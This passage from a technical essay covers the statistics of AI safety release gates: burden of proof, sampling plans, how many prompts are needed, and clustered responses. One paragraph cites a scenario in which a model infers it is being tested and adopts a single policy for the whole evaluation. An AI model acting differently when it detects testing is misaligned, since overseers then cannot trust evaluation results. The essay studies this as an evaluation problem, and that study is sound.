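A gate can use both the proof-of-safety and proof-of-breach rules if it has a third verdict. The model passes if its upper bound is below L and fails if its lower bound is above L. If L lies between the two bounds, the result is undecided. In the running case, six or fewer harmful responses are a pass, 19 or more are a fail, and seven to 18 are undecided. Twelve harmful responses, for example, are compatible with rates from about 0.06% to 0.16%.

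This arrangement keeps both error rates to at most 5% at any sample size. A small test no longer favours either side, because its usual result is "undecided". Larger tests are also often undecided when a model's rate is close to the limit. With 12,000 prompts, the test is undecided 92% of the time for a model at exactly 0.1%, 56% of the time for one at 0.15%, and 39% of the time for one at 0.05%.

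Measurement guides treat this as a normal outcome. When a measurement's interval straddles the limit, JCGM labels the result "conformity cannot be decided" unless the inspector knows more about the distribution. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, divides such cases into two categories in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). A result on the right side of the limit but within the margin is a "conditional pass", and one just over the limit is a "conditional fail". For the counts here, seven to 11 would be a conditional pass and 12 to 18 a conditional fail. The labels show which way the evidence leans, but ILAC warns that the chance of a wrong verdict near the limit can reach 50%, so a conditional pass should not count as a pass, even with a caveat.

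After an undecided result, the tester can collect more responses if a rule for extending the test was set before anyone saw the count. The developer can also limit the release to fewer users or to uses where the harm matters less. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that making developers demonstrate safety could encourage phased releases of this kind. Another option is to improve the model or its filters and test the new system from scratch.

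An inconclusive result does not show whether the model's harm rate is above or below the limit. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, describes the mistake of treating inconclusive evidence about a programme as evidence that it had no effect. A release report would make a similar mistake if it described 15 harmful responses in 12,000 as "no significant evidence that the model exceeds the limit". That description is true, but the same data also provide no significant evidence that the model is below the limit.

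When the evidence doesn't establish whether the harm rate is above or below the limit, the proof-of-safety rule holds the model back and the proof-of-breach rule releases it, so an institution's choice of rule determines who bears the burden of proof.

### The burden on the developer

Regulators in other fields use both approaches. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* describes two starting positions for a new substance, which can be presumed unsafe until someone proves it safe or presumed safe until someone proves it unsafe. In Europe, the starting position depends on the claim. According to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, a drug company seeking to show that a medicine works must reject the hypothesis that it has no effect, whereas a company seeking to show that a food is safe must reject the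 hypothesis that it has an effect.

In AI, the proposal to put the burden of proof on developers is usually called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Affirmative safety* (2024) calls for positive evidence that risks are below acceptable levels, not just an absence of clear evidence of danger. *Taking control* (2023) objects that frameworks built on tests for dangerous capabilities do the opposite, because they let development continue until someone detects a danger.

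Those who would place the burden of proof on developers often argue that developers have better access to information. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observes that developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and that few developers would fall under the requirement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows Judge Weeramantry's argument, from his dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings, that the party creating a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. This argument is strongest before release, because anyone with enough money can send a public model 12,000 prompts. Even after release, though, only the developer may know how it trained the model or which filters are running.

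Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden of proof on safety partly because firms then know they must research the risks of their products. The same incentive applies to the sample sizes in the table. A developer has a reason to run a large test only if an inconclusive result would delay the release.

The main objection to the rule is that it will hold back safe models. Feng and colleagues call this the "unnecessary withholding of safe and useful models" and consider it as important as the risk of certifying an unsafe one. Sachs reports that Cass Sunstein and other critics reject the strong precautionary principle as paralyzing, inflexible and extreme. The objection has some force in the running case, where a model fails 39% of the time if its true harm rate is half the limit and 91% of the time if it is nine-tenths of the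 limit. When such a model fails, the people who would have used it lose its benefits even though it meets the regulator's standard.

Supporters can answer that the loss shrinks as developers run larger tests and aim further below the limit. A model whose harm rate is a quarter of the limit passes 97% of the time when tested with 12,000 prompts. JCGM similarly notes that a factory process that rarely makes items near the limit leaves less opportunity for wrong decisions. But a small developer with a good model may not be able to afford large tests.

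Kaur sets the burden of proof by weighing the losses from two mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and unnecessarily delaying an acceptable one. A decision maker should release a model if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the loss from an unsafe release, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable, multiplied by the loss from an unnecessary delay. For a test of 12,000 prompts, suppose the harm rate is either 0.1%, which is unacceptable, or 0.05%, which is acceptable, and that both are equally likely before the test. If the two losses are equal, the model should pass with up to eight harmful responses. The limit falls to five if the loss from an unsafe release is ten times the loss from a delay, and to two if it is 100 times as large.

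The proof-of-safety rule's cutoff of six is appropriate if clearing an unsafe model is between about three and six times as bad as failing a safe one. For categories such as advice on indiscriminate weapons, many people would put that ratio far higher, and a 5% error level would then be too lenient. For a category in which each harmful response does little damage, it might be too strict. These figures depend on the assumption that the model has one of two equally likely harm rates, but they show that the burden of proof can be made stricter or looser. A regulator who finds the proof-of-safety rule too harsh can openly raise the error level and still require evidence that the rate is below the limit.

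There is also a case for the observed-rate rule when the limit already allows for typical measurement uncertainty. ILAC notes that some standards set limits this way, and inspectors then compare the measured value with the limit directly. If a regulator can tolerate a harm rate of 0.2% and has set the limit at 0.1% to leave a margin, requiring proof of a rate under 0.1% would add a second margin. With 12,000 prompts, the observed-rate rule passes a model at 0.2% only 0.3% of the time. The same margin is almost useless with 100 prompts, so a limit of this kind needs a minimum sample size.

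### When a regulator must prove a breach

The proof-of-breach rule is appropriate when an authority accuses someone of exceeding a limit and proposes to punish them, because the accuser ordinarily has to prove the accusation. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* contrasts this principle with the reversed burden of proof in precautionary regulation.

JCGM gives the example of a speeding ticket where the limit is 100 km/h and the radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only for a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. Some drivers doing 103 km/h will escape a ticket, which the police accept to avoid penalizing drivers who obeyed the law. ILAC gives an example from anti-doping. Before treating a sample as a violation, the World Anti-Doping Agency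 adds a margin of 1.645 standard uncertainties to the threshold, the same multiplier as in a one-sided 95% bound.

On this standard, a regulator that audits a released model with 12,000 prompts could allege a breach of a 0.1% limit if it found 19 or more harmful responses. It would detect a model with a true rate of 0.2% in 87% of audits, but in only 14% if it used 1,000 prompts. A regulator that chooses the number of prompts therefore has a reason to run a large test. In a release gate, the developer usually chooses the number and benefits from an inconclusive result, so the same rule gives it a reason to run a small one.

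The two standards can apply to one model without contradiction. If a model gives 15 harmful responses in 12,000, the developer cannot show that it is under the limit and so has no right to a certificate. The regulator cannot show that the model is over the limit, so it has no grounds for a fine. If the law also requires developers to hold evidence that their models are under the limit, the regulator can act when that evidence is missing, which is much easier to establish than the harm rate.

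## How many prompts to run and how many failures to allow

Under the proof-of-safety rule, a good model's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of prompts, so the tester should choose that number in advance. Factory inspectors face the same problem with goods they can't check one by one, and they solve it with acceptance sampling. The inspector draws n items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. The number c is called the acceptance number, and the pair (n, c) is called a sampling plan.

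Inspectors judge a sampling plan by two risks. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch bad enough to reject. For a safety gate, this is the false-pass probability of a model at the limit. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch good enough to accept. For a safety gate, this is the false-fail probability of a model at some lower harm rate, which the tester has to specify.

### Three plans for a 1% limit

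Take a limit of 1% and a consumer's risk of 5%. If the plan allows no harmful responses, a model at the limit passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the tester needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and the smallest n that satisfies this is 299. If the plan allows one harmful response, the model can also pass with exactly one, and the condition becomes

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

There is no simple algebraic solution for n, but a computer can try each value in turn. The left side falls from 5.02% at 472 prompts to 4.98% at 473, so 473 is the smallest n that works. Allowing two harmful responses adds a third term, [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.01² × 0.99ⁿ⁻², and raises the smallest n to 628. The three plans are (299, 0), (473, 1) and (628, 2). They give the same verdicts as comparing the exact 95% upper bound with the limit.

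Allowing one failure requires 174 more prompts than allowing none. Allowing a second requires another 155, and a third another 145. These increases keep shrinking towards 100, the number of prompts in which a model at the limit produces one harmful response on average.

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability that the plan passes a model against the model's true harm rate. The table gives points on the curves for the three plans.

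| True harm rate | (299, 0) | (473, 1) | (628, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

All three curves start at 100% for a model that never produces harm and meet at 5% at the limit. Between those points, the curve for (299, 0) drops steeply from the start, while the curve for (628, 2) stays almost flat up to a harm rate of about 0.1% and then falls. A perfect test's curve would stay at 100% up to the limit and fall to zero there, and larger plans come closer to that shape.

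A model at the limit has the same chance of passing a plan that allows no harmful responses in 299 prompts as one that allows two in 628. The zero-failure plan is stricter only for models below the limit. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails the zero-failure plan 26% of the time and the two-failure plan 3% of the time. The zero-failure plan makes sense when prompts are expensive or when the developer expects a harm rate far below a tenth of the limit.

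### Models closer to the limit

The three plans are not much use for a model at half the limit, because it fails each of them at least 61% of the time. The tester can find a plan that passes such a model with 80% probability by raising c one step at a time, finding the smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk to 5%, and checking the power at 0.5%. With c = 11, the plan needs 1,818 prompts and the power is 79%. With c = 12, it needs 1,941 prompts and the power is 82%. The tester therefore needs about 2,000 prompts, more than six times as many as the zero-failure plan requires.

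A formula based on the normal approximation shows why the number grows:

n ≈ [(z₁ × √(L(1 − L)) + z₂ × √(p(1 − p))) / (L − p)]²

Here L is the limit, p is the lower harm rate at which the tester wants good power, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% consumer's risk, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With L = 1% and p = 0.5%, the formula gives 1,990 prompts, close to the 1,941 from the exact binomial calculation. The approximation is poor when c is very small, so the first three rows below use the exact calculation and the rest use the formula.

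| True harm rate | Prompts for at least 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 |
| 0.25% | 773 |
| 0.5% | 1,941 |
| 0.75% | about 8,900 |
| 0.9% | about 59,000 |
| 0.95% | about 241,000 |

The gap between the limit and the true rate, L − p, is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, as it does when the true rate goes from 0.9% to 0.95%. This happens because the random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of n. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the gap is zero and no number of prompts will be enough.

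Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. With a limit of 0.1%, a zero-failure plan needs 2,995 prompts, and giving a model with a true harm rate of 0.05% an 80% chance of passing takes about 19,400.

A developer can estimate the model's harm rate with a small pilot test on separate prompts before choosing a plan. If the estimate is 0.9%, it is probably better to lower the rate through further training or better filters than to pay for a test of 59,000 prompts. At a rate of 0.5%, the test would need only a thirtieth as many prompts, and users would get a safer model.

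### The chance that a passed model is unsafe

A 5% consumer's risk doesn't tell users what share of passed models are unsafe, because that also depends on which models developers submit.

The share of passing models that are unsafe depends on the mix of models submitted, even when the plan and its 5% risk stay the same. For example, if developers submit 1,000 models to a gate that uses the plan (473, 1), 200 of them might have a harm rate of exactly 1% and the other 800 a rate of 0.1%. About 10 of the unsafe models (5%) and 734 of the safe ones pass, so 1.3% of the passing models are unsafe. If 800 are unsafe and 200 are safe instead, about 40 unsafe models and 184 safe ones pass, and the unsafe share rises to 18%.

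The answer also depends on how far below the threshold the safe models' harm rates are. If safe models are so close to the threshold that the gate fails most of them, unsafe models make up a larger share of those that pass.

| Share of submitted models that are unsafe | Share of passed models that are unsafe, if safe ones are at 0.1% | The same, if safe ones are at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
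| 20% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 39% |

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the ratio of unsafe models to safe ones:

odds after a pass = odds before × (false-pass probability / power)

If safe models have a harm rate of 0.1%, the factor in brackets is 0.0498/0.918, or 0.054, so a pass divides the odds by about 18. If their harm rate is 0.5%, a pass divides the odds by only about six. A larger plan therefore makes a pass more trustworthy even though its false-pass probability is no lower.

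These figures assume that every unsafe model is exactly at the limit, which is the worst case. An unsafe model with a 2% harm rate passes this plan less than once in a thousand tests. The harder problem is that nobody knows what share of submitted models are unsafe, so a tester can only try a range of values, as in the table.

### Choosing the error level from the costs

A tester who has an estimate of that share can use Kaur's comparison of expected losses to derive the error level instead of using the conventional 5%.

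Suppose 20% of submitted models have a harm rate of 1%, the rest have a rate of 0.5%, and the tester runs 1,941 prompts. Each additional harmful response roughly doubles the odds that the model has the unsafe 1% rate, so a larger loss from a false pass lowers the acceptance number.

| Loss from a false pass, relative to a false fail | Acceptance number | False-pass probability | Power at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
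| Equal | 15 | 19% | 96% |
| 10 times | 12 | 5% | 82% |
| 100 times | 9 | 0.7% | 50% |

The conventional 5% error level suits a tester who considers a false pass between eight and 16 times as bad as a false fail. If half the submitted models were unsafe, the same acceptance number would suit a ratio between two and four. Using a single error level for every harm category therefore implies a particular view of how bad each error is and how many submitted models are unsafe. A tester with this budget who considered a false pass 100 times as bad would have to fail half of the models at 0.5%. Running more prompts would reduce that share.

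### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and uses the same odds arithmetic to measure how much a run with no harmful responses should change a tester's mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio is

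[(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

For AdvBench's 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean run divides the odds that the model is unsafe by almost 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A clean run then lowers the odds by only 23%, because a model at either rate would probably produce one.

The next table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculates for each of four standards of evidence. Re-solving the formulas gives the same figures.

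| Unsafe harm rate | False passes held to 5% | Odds cut to a half | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column gives the number of prompts a regulator would need if it started from even odds and considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. This is three times the number in the column for a 5% false-pass risk.

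Kaur compares these requirements with eight public test suites. Seven have more than the 299 prompts required for a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 required for a 0.1% rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would have a 1.8% chance of completing HarmBench's 400 prompts without a harmful response. That chance rises to 67% at a rate of 0.1% and 96% at 0.01%. The largest suite in the comparison, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and does not try to elicit harmful responses. On a harm test of that size, a model with a 0.1% rate would have a 12% chance of giving no harmful responses.

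The harm rates in all these calculations are assumptions. Kaur took the reference points from sparse published estimates and did not run the suites on any model. The arithmetic shows which claims a suite of a given size could support, but it does not measure how harmful current models are.

When the unsafe rate is 1%, a run of 520 prompts is evidence of safety whether it contains no harmful responses or one. An unsafe model would produce about five, so a run with only one divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nearly seven. A clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful response. Kaur's paper presents this headline finding as a case where a clean result outweighs a failure, a description that needs care because both results favor the model. A single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, as Kaur also explains.

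Kaur also argues that no benchmark of feasible size can provide useful evidence for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit assumes that a benchmark can have at most 100,000 prompts and that useful evidence must halve the odds. The limit depends on the budget, so a developer willing to run a million prompts would lower it tenfold.

According to Kaur, a better way to judge models near the boundary is to use a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply. Suppose a skilled team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and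 to estimate the 90% figure a laboratory would have to try the attack on a model it knows is unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt in light of the last response.

### When the required rate is extremely low

Aircraft, nuclear and car engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to make either kind of risk acceptable.

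They then asked whether engineers could reach the target faster by finding and fixing faults. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell steeply with each fault removed. If that trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures so rarely.

Butler and Finelli found a theoretical exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Whether testing is practical depends on the ratio of inputs the tester can run to inputs the system will receive in use. For a chatbot, this ratio may be too low. If a model will receive a billion requests of some kind each month and the goal is less than one harmful response a month, a zero-failure test at 5% risk needs three billion prompts, or three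 months of traffic.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. With a shorter test, most of the confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand.

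Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company using the zero-failure plan would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common, so the equivalent tests are manageable, requiring 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

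Since real cars will sometimes kill people, they also calculated the distance needed to show that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one are better than human drivers. The distance is 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing this and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For cars that are only 5% better, it is 215 billion.

Their formula requires a smaller sample than the one given earlier because it includes only the random variation expected at the lower rate. Including the variation at the human rate raises the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. For the 1% harm limit, their formula would give a sample of 1,237 prompts to pass a model at half the limit with 80% probability. An exact plan of that size allows six harmful responses and passes such a model only 58% of the time.

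### Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

The main reply to these results is that engineers already know how they designed a new system, what they verified and how its predecessors behaved. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to use such knowledge without a full prior distribution, which an assessor could seldom justify. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and takes the most pessimistic conclusion.

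The 275 million miles fall to 69 million with 90% prior confidence and rise to 476 million with only 10%. For a 1% harm limit and a target 100 times lower, the same formula gives 76 clean prompts with 90% prior confidence and 517 with 10%, compared with 299 for the ordinary plan.

The shorter test relies on a Bayesian bound, which doesn't cap false passes at 5%. A model whose harm rate is exactly 1% gets through 76 prompts with no failures 47% of the time, so a regulator that has promised that cap can't accept the shorter test, however confident the developer is.

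The 90% is also hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues expect it to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A language model may have no equivalent. A developer could cite its record instead, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in a row, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. If success means a harm rate under 0.01%, each of the eight earlier models would need about 30,000 clean prompts to show it, so most of the testing would have been done on those models instead. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

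Carrying evidence over from one version to the next can even increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then updates it. Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, but 170 million if the assessor is only 80% confident. That is more than the old version needed. The assessor's 90% confidence applied to the old version, and the weaker belief that the update did no harm is a poor substitute. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a related analysis from 2026, gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one driving environment replace only about 120 in another, even though the new environment has fewer adverse conditions.

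It also matters whether the old records distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A developer who has only a combined count of harmful responses from an earlier model should expect a similar risk when using it to support a claim about one category.

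Cheaper computing has weakened the original objection in another way. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after two decades, accepts that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but adds that doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. It also explains that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and rejects the common reading that the earlier paper had set a fixed limit.

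Their 1993 paper had suggested another solution, which was to design systems so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

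## When test responses are not independent

The sampling plans above require independent trials. A tester who is short of prompts may try to reach the required number by sampling each prompt several times. Running 1,000 prompts ten times each produces 10,000 responses, but these aren't 10,000 independent trials, because responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. If a prompt has elicited harm in all nine runs so far, the tester learns very little from a tenth.

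### Three rates from one test

Suppose three models take this test and each gives 80 harmful responses. Model A gives one harmful response to each of 80 prompts, Model B gives four to each of 20, and Model C gives ten to each of eight.

For all three models, 0.8% of responses to these 1,000 prompts are harmful. The share of prompts that yield harm at least once in ten tries is 8% for Model A, 2% for Model B and 0.8% for Model C. The gate's harm rate, p, is the rate over new prompts of the same kind. The best estimate of p is 0.8% for every model, but it is much less certain for Model C because it depends on how many rare, very bad prompts happened to be in the sample.

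A model can pass on one of these rates and fail on another. With a limit of 5% on the share of prompts that ever yield harm, Model A clearly fails and Model C clearly passes. With a limit of 1% on p, Model A passes and Model C's result is undecided, as the calculation below shows.

The share of prompts that ever yield harm also depends on the number of tries. If every prompt had the same 0.8% chance of eliciting harm, about 8% of prompts would elicit it within ten tries and 55% within 100. But if eight prompts in 1,000 always elicited harm and the rest never did, the share would stay at 0.8% however many times the tester tried. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests and cautions that success in the best of 100 does not estimate the probability that a single response fails. It also argues that safety guarantees should cover the cumulative risk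 from repeated attempts. The cumulative rate is the relevant one if the concern is a user who keeps resubmitting a request, but the limit must then state the number of attempts.

### The design effect

Let θ be one prompt's own harm rate, which varies from prompt to prompt around the average p. The label on a single response, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, has variance p(1 − p). Two responses to the same prompt are both harmful with probability θ², which averages E(θ²) over the population, so their covariance is E(θ²) − p². This is the variance of θ. Dividing it by the variance of a single label gives the intraclass correlation:

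ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 if all prompts have the same harm rate and 1 if each prompt either always or never elicits harm.

The total number of harmful responses in m samples of one prompt has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms:

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent trials, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Anglin traces to a 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size:

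effective n = N × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts sampled ten times each, this is 10,000 if ρ = 0, about 5,300 if ρ = 0.1, 1,800 if ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 if ρ = 1. More samples per prompt can never raise it above N/ρ.

A tester can estimate the design effect with a cluster-robust standard error, which treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the expected number of harmful responses, m × p̂, from the observed number and squares the difference. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of responses. For Model B, the sum is

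20 × (4 − 0.08)² + 980 × (0 − 0.08)² = 313.6

and the standard error is 17.7/10,000, or 0.177%. The ordinary formula gives 0.089%. The square of the ratio between them is the design effect, 3.95, which corresponds to ρ = 0.33.

The table applies this to all three models, using the effective sample size and the observed rate in the exact formula for the one-sided 95% bound.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
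|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect | about 1 | 3.95 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 2,530 | 1,000 |
| Upper bound on p | 0.96% | 1.16% | 1.44% |
| Verdict at a 1% limit | Pass | Undecided | Undecided |

A tester who ignored clustering would calculate a bound of 0.96% for all three models and pass them. That bound is valid for the 1,000 tested prompts, because repeated responses to a fixed prompt are independent draws. However, it is too low for Models B and C on new prompts.

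### Related prompts

Different prompts can also form a cluster if they share a source text or template, or are translations of each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how clustering affected the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on ability tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,030. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the effective sample size was about 700 rather than 2,500. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

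Safety test sets often contain groups of related prompts. A developer may translate each harmful request into several languages or insert it into several jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. If one jailbreak works, it may work on dozens of requests, so the tester should cluster responses by jailbreak. The whole set may contain only 20 jailbreaks.

Kaur describes a more extreme case, in which a model that infers it is being tested might adopt a single policy for the whole evaluation, such as refusing everything. All its responses then depend on that one choice, so more prompts add little information about how the model behaves in use. A cluster adjustment can't detect this, because it assumes that separate clusters are independent.

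### Limits of the effective sample size

Entering the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula is a heuristic. The formula assumes whole-number counts from independent trials, but Model B's adjusted data are 20.2 harmful responses in 2,530. The adjustment matches only the variance of the clustered count, not the rest of its distribution, so the exact method's guarantee no longer applies.

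The larger problem is that the tester has to estimate ρ from the same data. Suppose 0.15% of prompts always elicit harm and the rest do so 0.1% of the time, for a true harm rate of 0.25%. In 22% of tests, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains none that always elicit harm. The tester then sees about ten harmful responses, nearly all from different prompts, which suggests almost no clustering and gives an upper bound of about 0.17%. With a limit of 0.25%, the chance of a false pass is over 20% instead of 5%, because a sample without the worst prompts leads the tester to underestimate both the harm rate and the correlation.

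The beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution instead of only its variance. It assumes that the prompts' harm rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average harm rate is a/(a + b), the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), and the probability of x harmful responses in m samples of one prompt is

P(x) = [m! / (x! (m − x)!)] × B(a + x, b + m − x) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's probabilities add up to 1. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the prompts and looks for the values of a and b that best explain the data. With dozens of failures, this can work well. With none, the data fit a small a equally well whatever the correlation, so the tester has to assume a value of ρ.

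The next table shows how much the 95% upper bound depends on that assumption when 1,000 prompts produce no harm in ten samples each.

| Assumed ρ | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 0.1 | 0.057% | 0.043% |
| 0.3 | 0.111% | 0.069% |
| 0.5 | 0.165% | 0.102% |
| 1 | 0.299% | 0.299% |

If the tester knew ρ, using the effective sample size would be somewhat cautious here. But a run with no harmful responses is compatible with every row of the table, and the bounds in those rows differ by a factor of ten.

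Cluster-robust standard errors are worse when no response is harmful, because every prompt then has the expected count of zero and the standard error is zero. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples prompts with all their responses, also gives an interval of zero width. If only one prompt elicits harm, and does so in all ten of its responses, the observed rate is 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is then 0.3% from the bootstrap and 0.26% from cluster-robust errors, but 0.47% from an exact calculation that treats the prompts as the trials.

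Anglin proposes adding an artificial cluster with one success and one failure before running the bootstrap. The interval then no longer has zero width, but for the clean run above it gives a bound of about 0.03%, as if all 10,000 responses were independent. Anglin developed the method for a different setting, with 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts and a classifier that was right 90% of the time. With about 30 texts per person and ρ near 0.1, a 95% interval that ignored clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Adjusting for the effective sample size and the small number of people raised that to close to 95%. The adjustment for a small number of clusters multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where t comes from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. It makes little difference with 1,000 prompts, but with 20 jailbreaks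 it reduces the effective sample size by about 12% at the two-sided 95% level.

When failures are few, the safest approach is to treat each prompt as one trial. The tester can apply the exact formula either to the first response to each prompt or to the number of prompts that yielded any harm. The second method also gives an upper bound on p, because a prompt is at least as likely to yield harm somewhere in ten responses as in a single response. Both methods require the prompts to be independent, but not an estimate of ρ. If 1,000 prompts yield no harmful responses, both give an upper bound of 0.30%, however many times the tester sampled each prompt.

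### NIST's mixed models

In February 2026, NIST published report AI 800-3 on these problems. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose estimating generalized accuracy, the rate over all similar items and not just the tested ones, with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, for a harm test, the model is

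log[θ / (1 − θ)] = μ + u

where μ is common to all prompts and u is a prompt-specific amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The tester estimates μ and σ, then averages θ over the distribution of u.

They compared methods on simulated data and on the 22 models' benchmark results mentioned earlier. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a simple average with the ordinary standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but they were the widest. Averaging several trials per question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further, while the accuracy estimates stayed similar. For accuracy on the fixed benchmark, the simple method's intervals were wider than necessary because they included uncertainty about the choice of questions.

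The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, results varied less within each question and more between questions, so the intraclass correlation was higher and repeating questions would add less information.

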